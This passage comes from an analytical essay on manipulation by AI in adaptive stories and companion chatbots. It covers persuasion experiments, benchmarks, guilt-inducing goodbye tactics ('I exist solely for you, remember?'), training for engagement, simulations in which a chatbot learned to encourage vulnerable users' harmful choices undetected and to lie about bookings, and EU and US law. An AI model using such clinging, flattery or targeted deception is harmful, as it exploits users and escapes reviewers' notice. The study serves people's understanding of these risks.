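Explicit steering produced significantly more change than non-explicit steering on only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs about finance, and strengthened and flipped beliefs about health. The researchers counted the techniques only in policy, where none of the four differences was significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy and that evaluators should measure both.

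That advice is sound, but the results don't show that manipulative techniques are useless. Explicit steering came out ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent, but the pattern fits a small benefit. For flipped beliefs on policy, the gap was just under four percentage points, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from two points against explicit steering to ten in its favour. The largest gap, 14 points for flipped preferences in health, came from conversations in which nobody had counted the techniques.

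Ordinary persuasion probably explains much of the model's success. Under non-explicit steering, 91% of its replies on policy contained none of the eight techniques. It still flipped 46% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 31% for the cards. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts did most to change political opinions.

But a reply can avoid all eight techniques and still be part of a hidden attempt to influence someone. In the policy experiments, the model argued for one side without saying so, yet participants on average rated it 3.70 out of 5 for giving "a balanced and objective perspective" and 3.64 for prioritising the decision that was best for them. Susser and colleagues treat concealment as central to manipulation, so on their account this misplaced trust matters more than the number of appeals to guilt.

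Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test, with 610 people in the UK, which also found that propensity and efficacy can differ. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Google judged that the model did not reach the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, which requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in ways that could add to severe harm. Google has since released more capable models, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses the risk of harmful manipulation.

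### Tests without people

Experiments on this scale are slow and expensive, so many researchers test models without human participants. *DarkBench* (2025) sends models 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, such as flattery and tactics for keeping users talking, and has other models judge the replies. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model before its release. The test measures a model's propensity to use these patterns but cannot show whether a reply would influence anyone.

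Tests of this kind can also cover subjects that would be unethical to try on people. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions, including support for radicalisation. That willingness is worth knowing about even if the arguments would not persuade anyone. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the latest GPT and Claude models tested almost always refused on extreme topics.

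Some benchmarks also try to measure whether manipulation succeeds, by having a language model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios on each of 13 models, with GPT-4o as the user. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, manipulation scores correlated with the user's resistance at −0.89, meaning the simulated user tended to give in more to more manipulative models. Of the individual techniques, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with resistance, at −0.81.

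DeepMind's human participants showed nearly the opposite pattern for guilt and fear. This may be partly because the two studies defined their techniques differently, and because correlations are usually stronger between averages than across individual conversations. But GPT-4o may also comply under pressure that would irritate a person. It both played the user and judged the conversations, so its assumptions about how manipulation affects people could have influenced both scores.

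Simulated users can even distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative technique rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants converse.

### An illustration: testing the lighthouse story

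Researchers could adapt DeepMind's design to an interactive story. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced that the company was releasing the materials needed to run its studies. The following example, with invented numbers, uses the lighthouse story and a proposal to close a coastguard station.

1. A week before playing, participants rate ten local policies from 0 to 100. The closure is one of them, so its presence gives little away.
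2. The researchers assign them at random to four groups. One plays a fixed story, in which Ines says the same things to everyone who makes the same choices. Another plays an adaptive version with the same facts and choices, but with a hidden goal of increasing opposition to the closure. A third plays that version with added instructions to use manipulative techniques. The last group plays an unrelated story.
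3. Straight afterwards, everyone rates the policies again and can give part of a bonus to a campaign for or against the closure.
4. A month later, everyone rates the policies once more.

Suppose average opposition starts at 50 in every group and stays there after the unrelated story, but rises to 56 after the fixed story and 62 after the adaptive one. The story itself accounts for six points and the adaptation for another six. If the figures a month later are 53 and 55, the adaptation is adding only two points. DeepMind's study had no follow-up, so it cannot show whether the effects it measured faded this way.

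Coding the techniques would be harder in a story than in a chatbot conversation. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear includes inventing a danger, which would cover most horror fiction. Coders would need to record who is speaking, whom the words are meant to influence, and whether a claim is about the story or the real world. For example, Ines would be telling a story if she said that something is moving in the cellar, but she would be making a claim about the real world if she said that no other rescue boat can reach this coast within an hour. The player may believe that claim when the vote comes, and coders can check whether it is true.

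They would also need the drama manager's log. A chatbot can influence a user only through words, but a drama manager can also trigger events, such as a storm just as the player begins to doubt Ines. A transcript of what she says would not record the timing of that storm.

Such an experiment would have to be large. DeepMind measured flipped beliefs on policy with about 500 people per group and still couldn't distinguish a ten-point benefit from none. The difference between an adaptive story and a good fixed one may well be smaller. After the final ratings, the researchers could tell players about the hidden goal and ask whether they would still have agreed to play.

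## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Millions of people choose to talk with companion chatbots, whereas DeepMind had to pay people to talk with Gemini about public policy. A companion chatbot is a language model playing a character, such as a friend, a lover or someone from a film, who responds to what the user seems to feel. The user and the character make up a story as they go, so this is also interactive narrative, though the story usually has no ending. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions.

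People felt drawn to needy characters before language models existed. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital baby alien that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. But companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so the companies that own them gain when people stay longer. In the lighthouse story, the player leaves at dawn. If a company rented out Ines by the month, it would have a financial reason to keep the player from leaving.

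The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. The list comes from a review of earlier research, so it doesn't show how common each pattern is. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides good figures for one pattern, based on how companions reply when a user says goodbye.

### What the apps replied

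Many people say goodbye to software. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. Software can use a goodbye to detect when someone means to leave, which a drama manager would otherwise have to infer.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply and looked for emotional manipulation. They found six tactics, listed here with each one's share of the manipulative replies:

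- Premature exit (34%): the user is leaving too soon. "You're leaving already?"
- Emotional neglect (21%): leaving will hurt the character. "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- Pressure to respond (20%): the character demands an answer.
- Fear of missing out (16%): the character has something to tell or show the user.
- Restraint (13%): the character grabs the user's arm, or forbids the user to go.
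- Ignoring the goodbye (3%): the character carries on as if the user hadn't said it.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

PolyBuzz's characters used at least one tactic in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31%.

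Some of these replies, such as "You're leaving already?", are less objectionable because a friendly host might say the same. Excluding all 128 replies in that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps still used some other tactic. A more serious difficulty is that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer huge numbers of characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A vampire character who seizes the user's arm may only be staying in role, so the differences between apps could partly reflect which characters their users like.

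### What the replies did to people

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with it for 15 minutes, and the software then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or a message using one of the five tactics. Participants could then press a button to leave, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

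In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange in which a user said goodbye and an imaginary app replied, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table gives those ratings.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
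| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The study's widely quoted "14×" comes from the messages column, which shows an increase from 0.23 to 3.60. That increase is large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a polite farewell. The strongest tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer. It also had a built-in advantage, because people had to write back to hear the "one more thing" Jessie said she wanted to say.

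Many of the extra messages came from people trying to leave, though an app that counts messages would record them all as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and one participant reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Others were less gentle, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

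A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a neutral farewell to test whether people stayed because they were having fun. After a 15-minute chat, the line raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. However, the experiment measured enjoyment by asking people whether they had thought continuing would be fun, so it didn't measure whether they enjoyed what followed. The line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15.

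These conversations were all short, and participants said goodbye because the software prompted them to. Someone leaving to catch a train would be harder to delay. On the other hand, guilt explained none of the effect on these participants, who had no history with the character, but it might matter much more to someone who has confided in the same character for a year.

### Clinginess and cliffhangers

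Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more eager to quit, warn others and see the company sued. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, had no significant effect on any of these. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. But participants did rate the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they noticed something without holding it against the app. A company guided by complaints would remove the restraint and neglect messages and keep those that use fear of missing out, much as a designer of *Anchorhead* might replace visible barriers with hints.

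Noticing the manipulation may still help users leave. A later summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to let curiosity keep them talking.

On Noggle's account, emotional neglect is the clearest case of manipulation. The line invites the user to feel guilty about abandoning someone, and that guilt is misplaced if closing an app harms nobody. If Ines begged the player not to leave the lighthouse, the same guilt would be part of the story. But a user who says goodbye is usually leaving the story for a real-life reason, such as needing to sleep.

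A companion's "one more thing" is closer to an ordinary cliffhanger, which readers forgive in novels. But unlike a novelist, who puts the cliffhanger at the end of a chapter and has already written what comes next, the companion produces the line when the user tries to leave and may have nothing to follow it with. On Klenk's account, whether this is manipulation depends on why the software selected the line.

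### Learning to cling

No one has shown that companies instructed their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. The replies may reflect the many novels in the models' training data in which lovers beg each other to stay. Training on users' reactions could also produce such replies, even if no one asked for them.

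Meta has described its own training in unusual detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how the company improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round went roughly like this:

1. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one.
2. A reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models learned to predict what users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.
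3. The chatbot drafted several replies to real users' messages, and the developers trained it on the drafts that scored best.
4. Reinforcement learning pushed it further towards replies that the reward model preferred.
5. The new version talked with a random group of users for a week while the old one talked with another, and Meta compared how much the two groups used it.

Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 increased use. The largest increase was 19.4%, counting only people who used the characters at all.

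Suppose a user types, "I should get to bed." If the character answers "Sleep well", the conversation ends, and the reply counts as a failure under the ten-minute measure. If it answers "Wait, there's something I never told you", the user probably writes back, and the reply counts as a success. Selecting training examples by this measure would favour replies like the second, even though nobody had considered how the character should respond when a user wants to leave.

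Nie and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the annotators' preferences counted for more than the users' behaviour. They did find that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up could learn to flatter. Partly for this reason, Meta used the predictions of user behaviour only to help pick training examples and kept them out of the reinforcement learning. Meta's engagement figures measure how much people used the characters, but not whether they were glad to have spent the time.

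### Finding the vulnerable few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which training a chatbot on user approval went badly. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, talked with simulated users, and other models decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process.

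In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, who approved when it encouraged them to give in. It gave sensible advice at first but began encouraging them within a few rounds. The researchers then ran a more realistic version in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else good advice.

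Such behaviour is hard to catch. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed little change.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that failed bookings had gone through, and it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

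The simulations included no real people, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, which is plausible.

Later work suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot can infer about its users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer is at fault. Before training, it sided with the writer in 34% of the cases where readers had blamed the writer. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who wanted approval raised that figure by three to four percentage points. If half the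 users had wanted approval, the figure would be about 50%.

The model had become more likely to side with everyone, not just approval-seekers. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The increase was 11 points for writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 for those who didn't. But when users' goals were visible during training, the model did single out approval-seekers. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became harder on other users.

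Real companion apps probably fall between these cases. Few users say they want flattery, but a character that has talked with someone for months has plenty of clues about whether they do. Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users for training, and neither study covered goodbyes.

Some evidence that approval pushes models towards flattery comes from outside simulations. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its chatbot too flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) limits its claim to automated grading that treats supportiveness as validating and deferring to the user. A company could define support differently, so the effect isn't inevitable.

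If chatbots discourage users from leaving because training selected whatever kept people talking, this would count as manipulation under Klenk's account, even though nobody intended it.

### Company for lonely people

The same research group has found that companions make people less lonely, apparently because users feel heard. In one of its studies, 314 people talked with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI Companionship*, a review of this research by dylanmercury, reports that the companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking with a person did. The review also cites a 2024 study in which a quarter of participants reported positive changes in their lives, such as less stress.

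Scientific American describes similar accounts from Replika users, many of whom said the app helped with mental-health conditions. Some preferred it to their real friends because it listened without judging. But the same research found replies that endorsed self-harm. Replika said on a safety page in 2023 that it had trained its models to respond more safely.

The benefits seem real, at least in the short term. Users' own accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments, because disappointed users tend to quit and may not write about the app. A week is also too short to show whether a companion helps someone find human company or replaces it. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accept that companion apps may offer cheap, accessible support, but argue that the apps exploit loneliness.

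The benefits of companion chatbots do not justify tactics that discourage users from leaving. Flourish offers companionship without these tactics, and De Freitas told Karpas that chatbots could in principle provide the benefits without the harms. But the benefits are a reason not to simply shut companions down. When Replika removed erotic role-play, its users reported something like grief.

### Lawsuits, settlements and a bankruptcy

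As of late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app maker's website. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, along with its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son.

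The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google said it hadn't made or distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

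The judge in Garcia's suit had not decided whether the chatbot was protected speech, so Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) went too far in reporting that courts had treated it as a product instead. No court will now decide the question in this case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and Garcia permanently withdrew the suit in October. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. The settlements contain no finding about what the chatbots did.

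Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, and the case was still open in the latest reports. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) says the complaint accuses them of marketing the app as safe for young people while it exposed children to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. A fuller version of the complaint, made public in October, alleges that chatbots sometimes advised users to harm themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

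These are allegations, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them by early December. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) notes that the company has since added safety measures. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour, which is some evidence about the app in October 2026 but very little about the 2025 conversations in the complaint.

Other states have brought cases over general-purpose chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on October 14. Moen found no rulings in those cases as of late October.

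Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since Dupré also mentions serious revenue problems (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Three days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They raised concerns about privacy as well as safety. Users had told these characters things they might not have told anyone else, and a buyer could own the records.

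## Laws on manipulative AI applied to adaptive stories

The American lawsuits over companion chatbots mostly rely on general rules about defective products and unfair trading. The European Union has a specific ban on manipulation by AI, in Article 5 of its AI Act. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But it covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and few adaptive stories come close to meeting that standard.

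### What the ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system, if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
3. They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
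4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

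The first condition excludes very little fiction. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which is drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. Conjurors and detective novelists routinely do this. "Purposefully" doesn't require that any person meant to manipulate, because the Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. A company therefore couldn't defend a companion that clings to users just by showing that nobody had asked for that behaviour. The ban also covers influence that isn't hidden, if people can't control or resist it, so it reaches some cases that Susser and colleagues' definition leaves out. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had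 the other two added.

For the second condition, a regulator has to show that a substantial effect on behaviour has occurred or is likely. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group a system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. This helps regulators assess adaptive stories, where the average player may never see the scene in question.

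Players of adaptive stories could often meet the third condition. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and few players know how a drama manager affects them. Still, the impairment has to be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims and accurate in its information.

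Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission looks at how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. A regulator has to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, distorted behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it can still break Article 5(1)(a).

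National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these two bans in place. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one of which concerns non-consensual intimate material.

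### A fright, a sale and a goodbye

The first example is a game that follows a target emotion curve, as PACE does. The manager works without the player's knowledge, so a regulator might well accept that it uses a covert technique. It may even change a decision, if the player runs upstairs to Ines. But a fright in a cellar is brief and the player came for it, so the case against the game fails for lack of harm. The Commission reaches the same result for a music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, provided it doesn't play them too many depressing ones.

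The answer could change if the player were a child and the curve served to prolong play. The Commission's examples of prohibited systems include a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive playing. The Commission lists lost sleep, poor concentration and worse school results among the likely harms.

Suppose a shop used Yu and Riedl's drama manager to sell a sequel, wording the offer to suit each player. The Act doesn't treat advertising as manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. But the Commission calls it manipulation when software secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

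A complaint about a €20 sequel would usually fail because losing €20 is not significant harm to most people. If a player spent the rent money because of the story, harm would be easy to show, and the dispute would be about whether the wording had impaired the player's decision. The complaint would be weak if the player could see the price and the real alternatives, but strong if they thought the purchase was part of the fiction.

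The cheap sale may still be illegal under EU consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm. The Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision, which describes the rewording problem quite well.

The third case is a companion that replies to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, that kind of reply kept people about 26 seconds longer than a kind farewell. The technique is plausibly manipulative and changes behaviour, but a 26-second delay is not a significant harm. Someone who said goodbye three times a day would lose about eight hours a year.

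Whether the ban applies depends on how the app's replies affect users over months. In the Commission's examples, a companion app can fall under the ban if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results. An app that uses human-like features to keep users engaged, without causing serious harm or unhealthy attachment, does not. A regulator would have to show which kind of app it was dealing with and that the app had caused the harm. Causation is difficult to prove when the heaviest users may already have been lonely or depressed, and the Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company couldn't reasonably foresee. If the user is a child, the regulator would not have to show under Article 5(1)(b) that the app impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, but would still have to prove harm.

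The kitchen scene, where Ines speaks to change a vote, probably falls outside the ban too, because a player who votes to keep a coastguard station has suffered no injury, illness or loss of money. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising may apply instead if a campaign pays for the story. It allows online targeting only with data that people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to have used this way, and it requires the advertiser to disclose the targeting.

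### Telling players about the AI

The Act's disclosure duties have no harm threshold. They have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Under the first duty, the provider of an AI system must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidance covers AI companions but not recommender systems, because recommenders don't hold a conversation. A drama manager that only chooses the next scene seems closer to a recommender. If a language model voices Ines, the developer may therefore have to tell players that she is an AI, but not that software chose her speech because their affection for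 her had just peaked.

Whether a character is obviously AI depends on who is playing. Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*, an article by a games lawyer, argues that the duty does cover game characters that converse in real time, and that whether a developer has to disclose them depends partly on the game's actual audience. An adult will probably assume that software is speaking for a lighthouse keeper in a game, but a seven-year-old may not.

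The second duty is that anyone who runs an emotion recognition system professionally must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives the example of a game that captures players' expressions, where a pop-up before launch is one way to give notice.

The Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it works from biometric data, which include faces, voices, heartbeats and the rhythm of someone's typing. The content of what they type doesn't count. This produces some strange results:

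- A game like *Nevermind*, which reads stress from heartbeats, would need a notice, if its software is sophisticated enough to count as AI.
- *Left 4 Dead*'s Director wouldn't, because it estimates tension from events in the game.
- A story that learned of a player's fear from the sentence "I'm afraid of being alone" wouldn't either, though it would know far more than a heart sensor could reveal.

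The notice also doesn't have to explain what the system is for, so a player could learn that a game reads her face without learning that it uses her expression to time a sale.

Most emotion recognition also falls into the Act's high-risk category, so companies will have to manage risks, check their data and provide human oversight. The July amendment postponed these duties to December 2027.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. PACE has no sensors, but a hospital that added heart monitors to keep trainees on an emotional curve could violate this ban. The Commission accepts some use of emotion recognition in training if the results can't influence anyone's assessment or promotion.

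### Companion laws in California, New York and China

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table gives the two state laws as first enacted and the Chinese rules as drafted, so it may not match later amendments or China's final text.

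| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Software that simulates a lasting relationship, remembers the user and asks unprompted about feelings | Public services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally |
| What users must be told | That it is AI, if a reasonable person might think it human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours | That it is not human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | That it is AI, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use |
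| What companies must prevent or prepare for | Content about suicide and self-harm; sexually explicit images for known minors | Users expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Emotional manipulation, and obstructing users who want to leave |
| Games | Exempt if the character can discuss only the game | No separate exemption | No separate exemption |

Only the Chinese draft deals directly with companions that manipulate users who try to say goodbye. Under both state laws, a companion could remind a user that it isn't human and then beg her to stay. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

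California's exemption for games is also narrow. It covers a character only if the character can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. A scripted Ines would easily qualify. If a general-purpose language model generated her lines, she might not, because she would probably respond to a player who told her about his depression. In New York, she would count as a companion only if she remembered the player between sessions and asked about his feelings, which a designer might want her to do.

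Neither state's law exempts fiction as such, and neither regulates a drama manager that changes story events instead of talking to the user. An author in either state could use one to steer a story along any emotional curve without having to tell anyone.

### Small effects on many people

The main objection to the EU's ban is that it overlooks small harms to large numbers of people. Suppose a million voters play the lighthouse story and it changes one vote in a hundred. That is 10,000 votes, enough to decide many elections, yet no player has suffered significant harm. Or suppose ten million users each lose 26 seconds to a guilt-inducing goodbye, a total of about 72,000 hours.

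The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant and allows regulators to consider indirect and systemic effects, but it insists that the effects on individuals be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, a trivial harm doesn't become serious because it affects many people, although a large audience can make an already serious harm worse. This standard is a poor fit for persuasive software, which tends to have modest average effects and can reach millions of people cheaply.

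Defenders of the threshold can point out that the other conditions are broad. Without the threshold, regulators might have to investigate every frightening soundtrack, misleading clue and well-timed advertisement made with AI. Studios would probably respond by making their stories blander. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and carries the Act's highest fines.

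This is a good argument against removing the significant-harm threshold, but a weaker one against lowering it for some decisions. European consumer law has no such threshold, and advertising has survived because the law covers only commercial dealings and its test is whether a practice would mislead or pressure an ordinary buyer. Legislators could write a similar rule for adaptive stories, limited to decisions with consequences outside the fiction, such as how to vote or when to log off. The cellar scene would stay legal however frightening it was. Regulators would still have to distinguish a story that manipulates voters from a political novel that moves them, and Ines's speech about the coastguard could fall into either category.

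## Proposed design safeguards

The law does not restrict most adaptive stories, so players depend largely on designers to protect them. Researchers have proposed safeguards ranging from a notice on the start screen to a change in what the drama manager maximises. Few of these have been tested in an interactive story, so most of the evidence comes from chatbots, recommender systems and simulated users.

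### Telling players what the story is for

The cheapest safeguard is a notice. A developer could tell players only that software adapts the story, or could also explain why. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a similar difference on 1,500 UK adults. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Only the notice varied:

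| Notice | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The instructions revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it was supposed to hide its goal. People who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking with an AI.

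Labels on written messages also seem to do little to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy and attributed it to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. These results are compatible, because people's ratings of an argument don't reliably predict whether it will change their minds.

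Gallegos and colleagues suspect that an AI label would matter more on a message that sounds personal. That seems likely for Quan and colleagues' health stories, which readers took for posts by other older adults, but less likely for Ines, since players already know she is invented. For the kitchen scene, a useful notice would explain that a campaign paid for the story and that the software brings up the coastguard vote when it estimates that the player is fondest of Ines.

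Such a notice may work less well in a story than in a chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the card just before a short conversation, but a player might reach Ines's speech six hours after the start screen. People may also get used to these notices and stop reading them. The experiment didn't test whether the notice helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, so a notice might make players dismiss a true warning about the coastguard along with an exaggerated one.

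Storytelling systems may need a notice about hidden persuasion even though it had little effect in a chatbot field study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform for four weeks. For the next eight, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. But the covert effect was small largely because suitable conversations rarely arose. A drama manager can bring up the subject itself, for example by having a character mention it over supper.

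### Would the explanation spoil the story?

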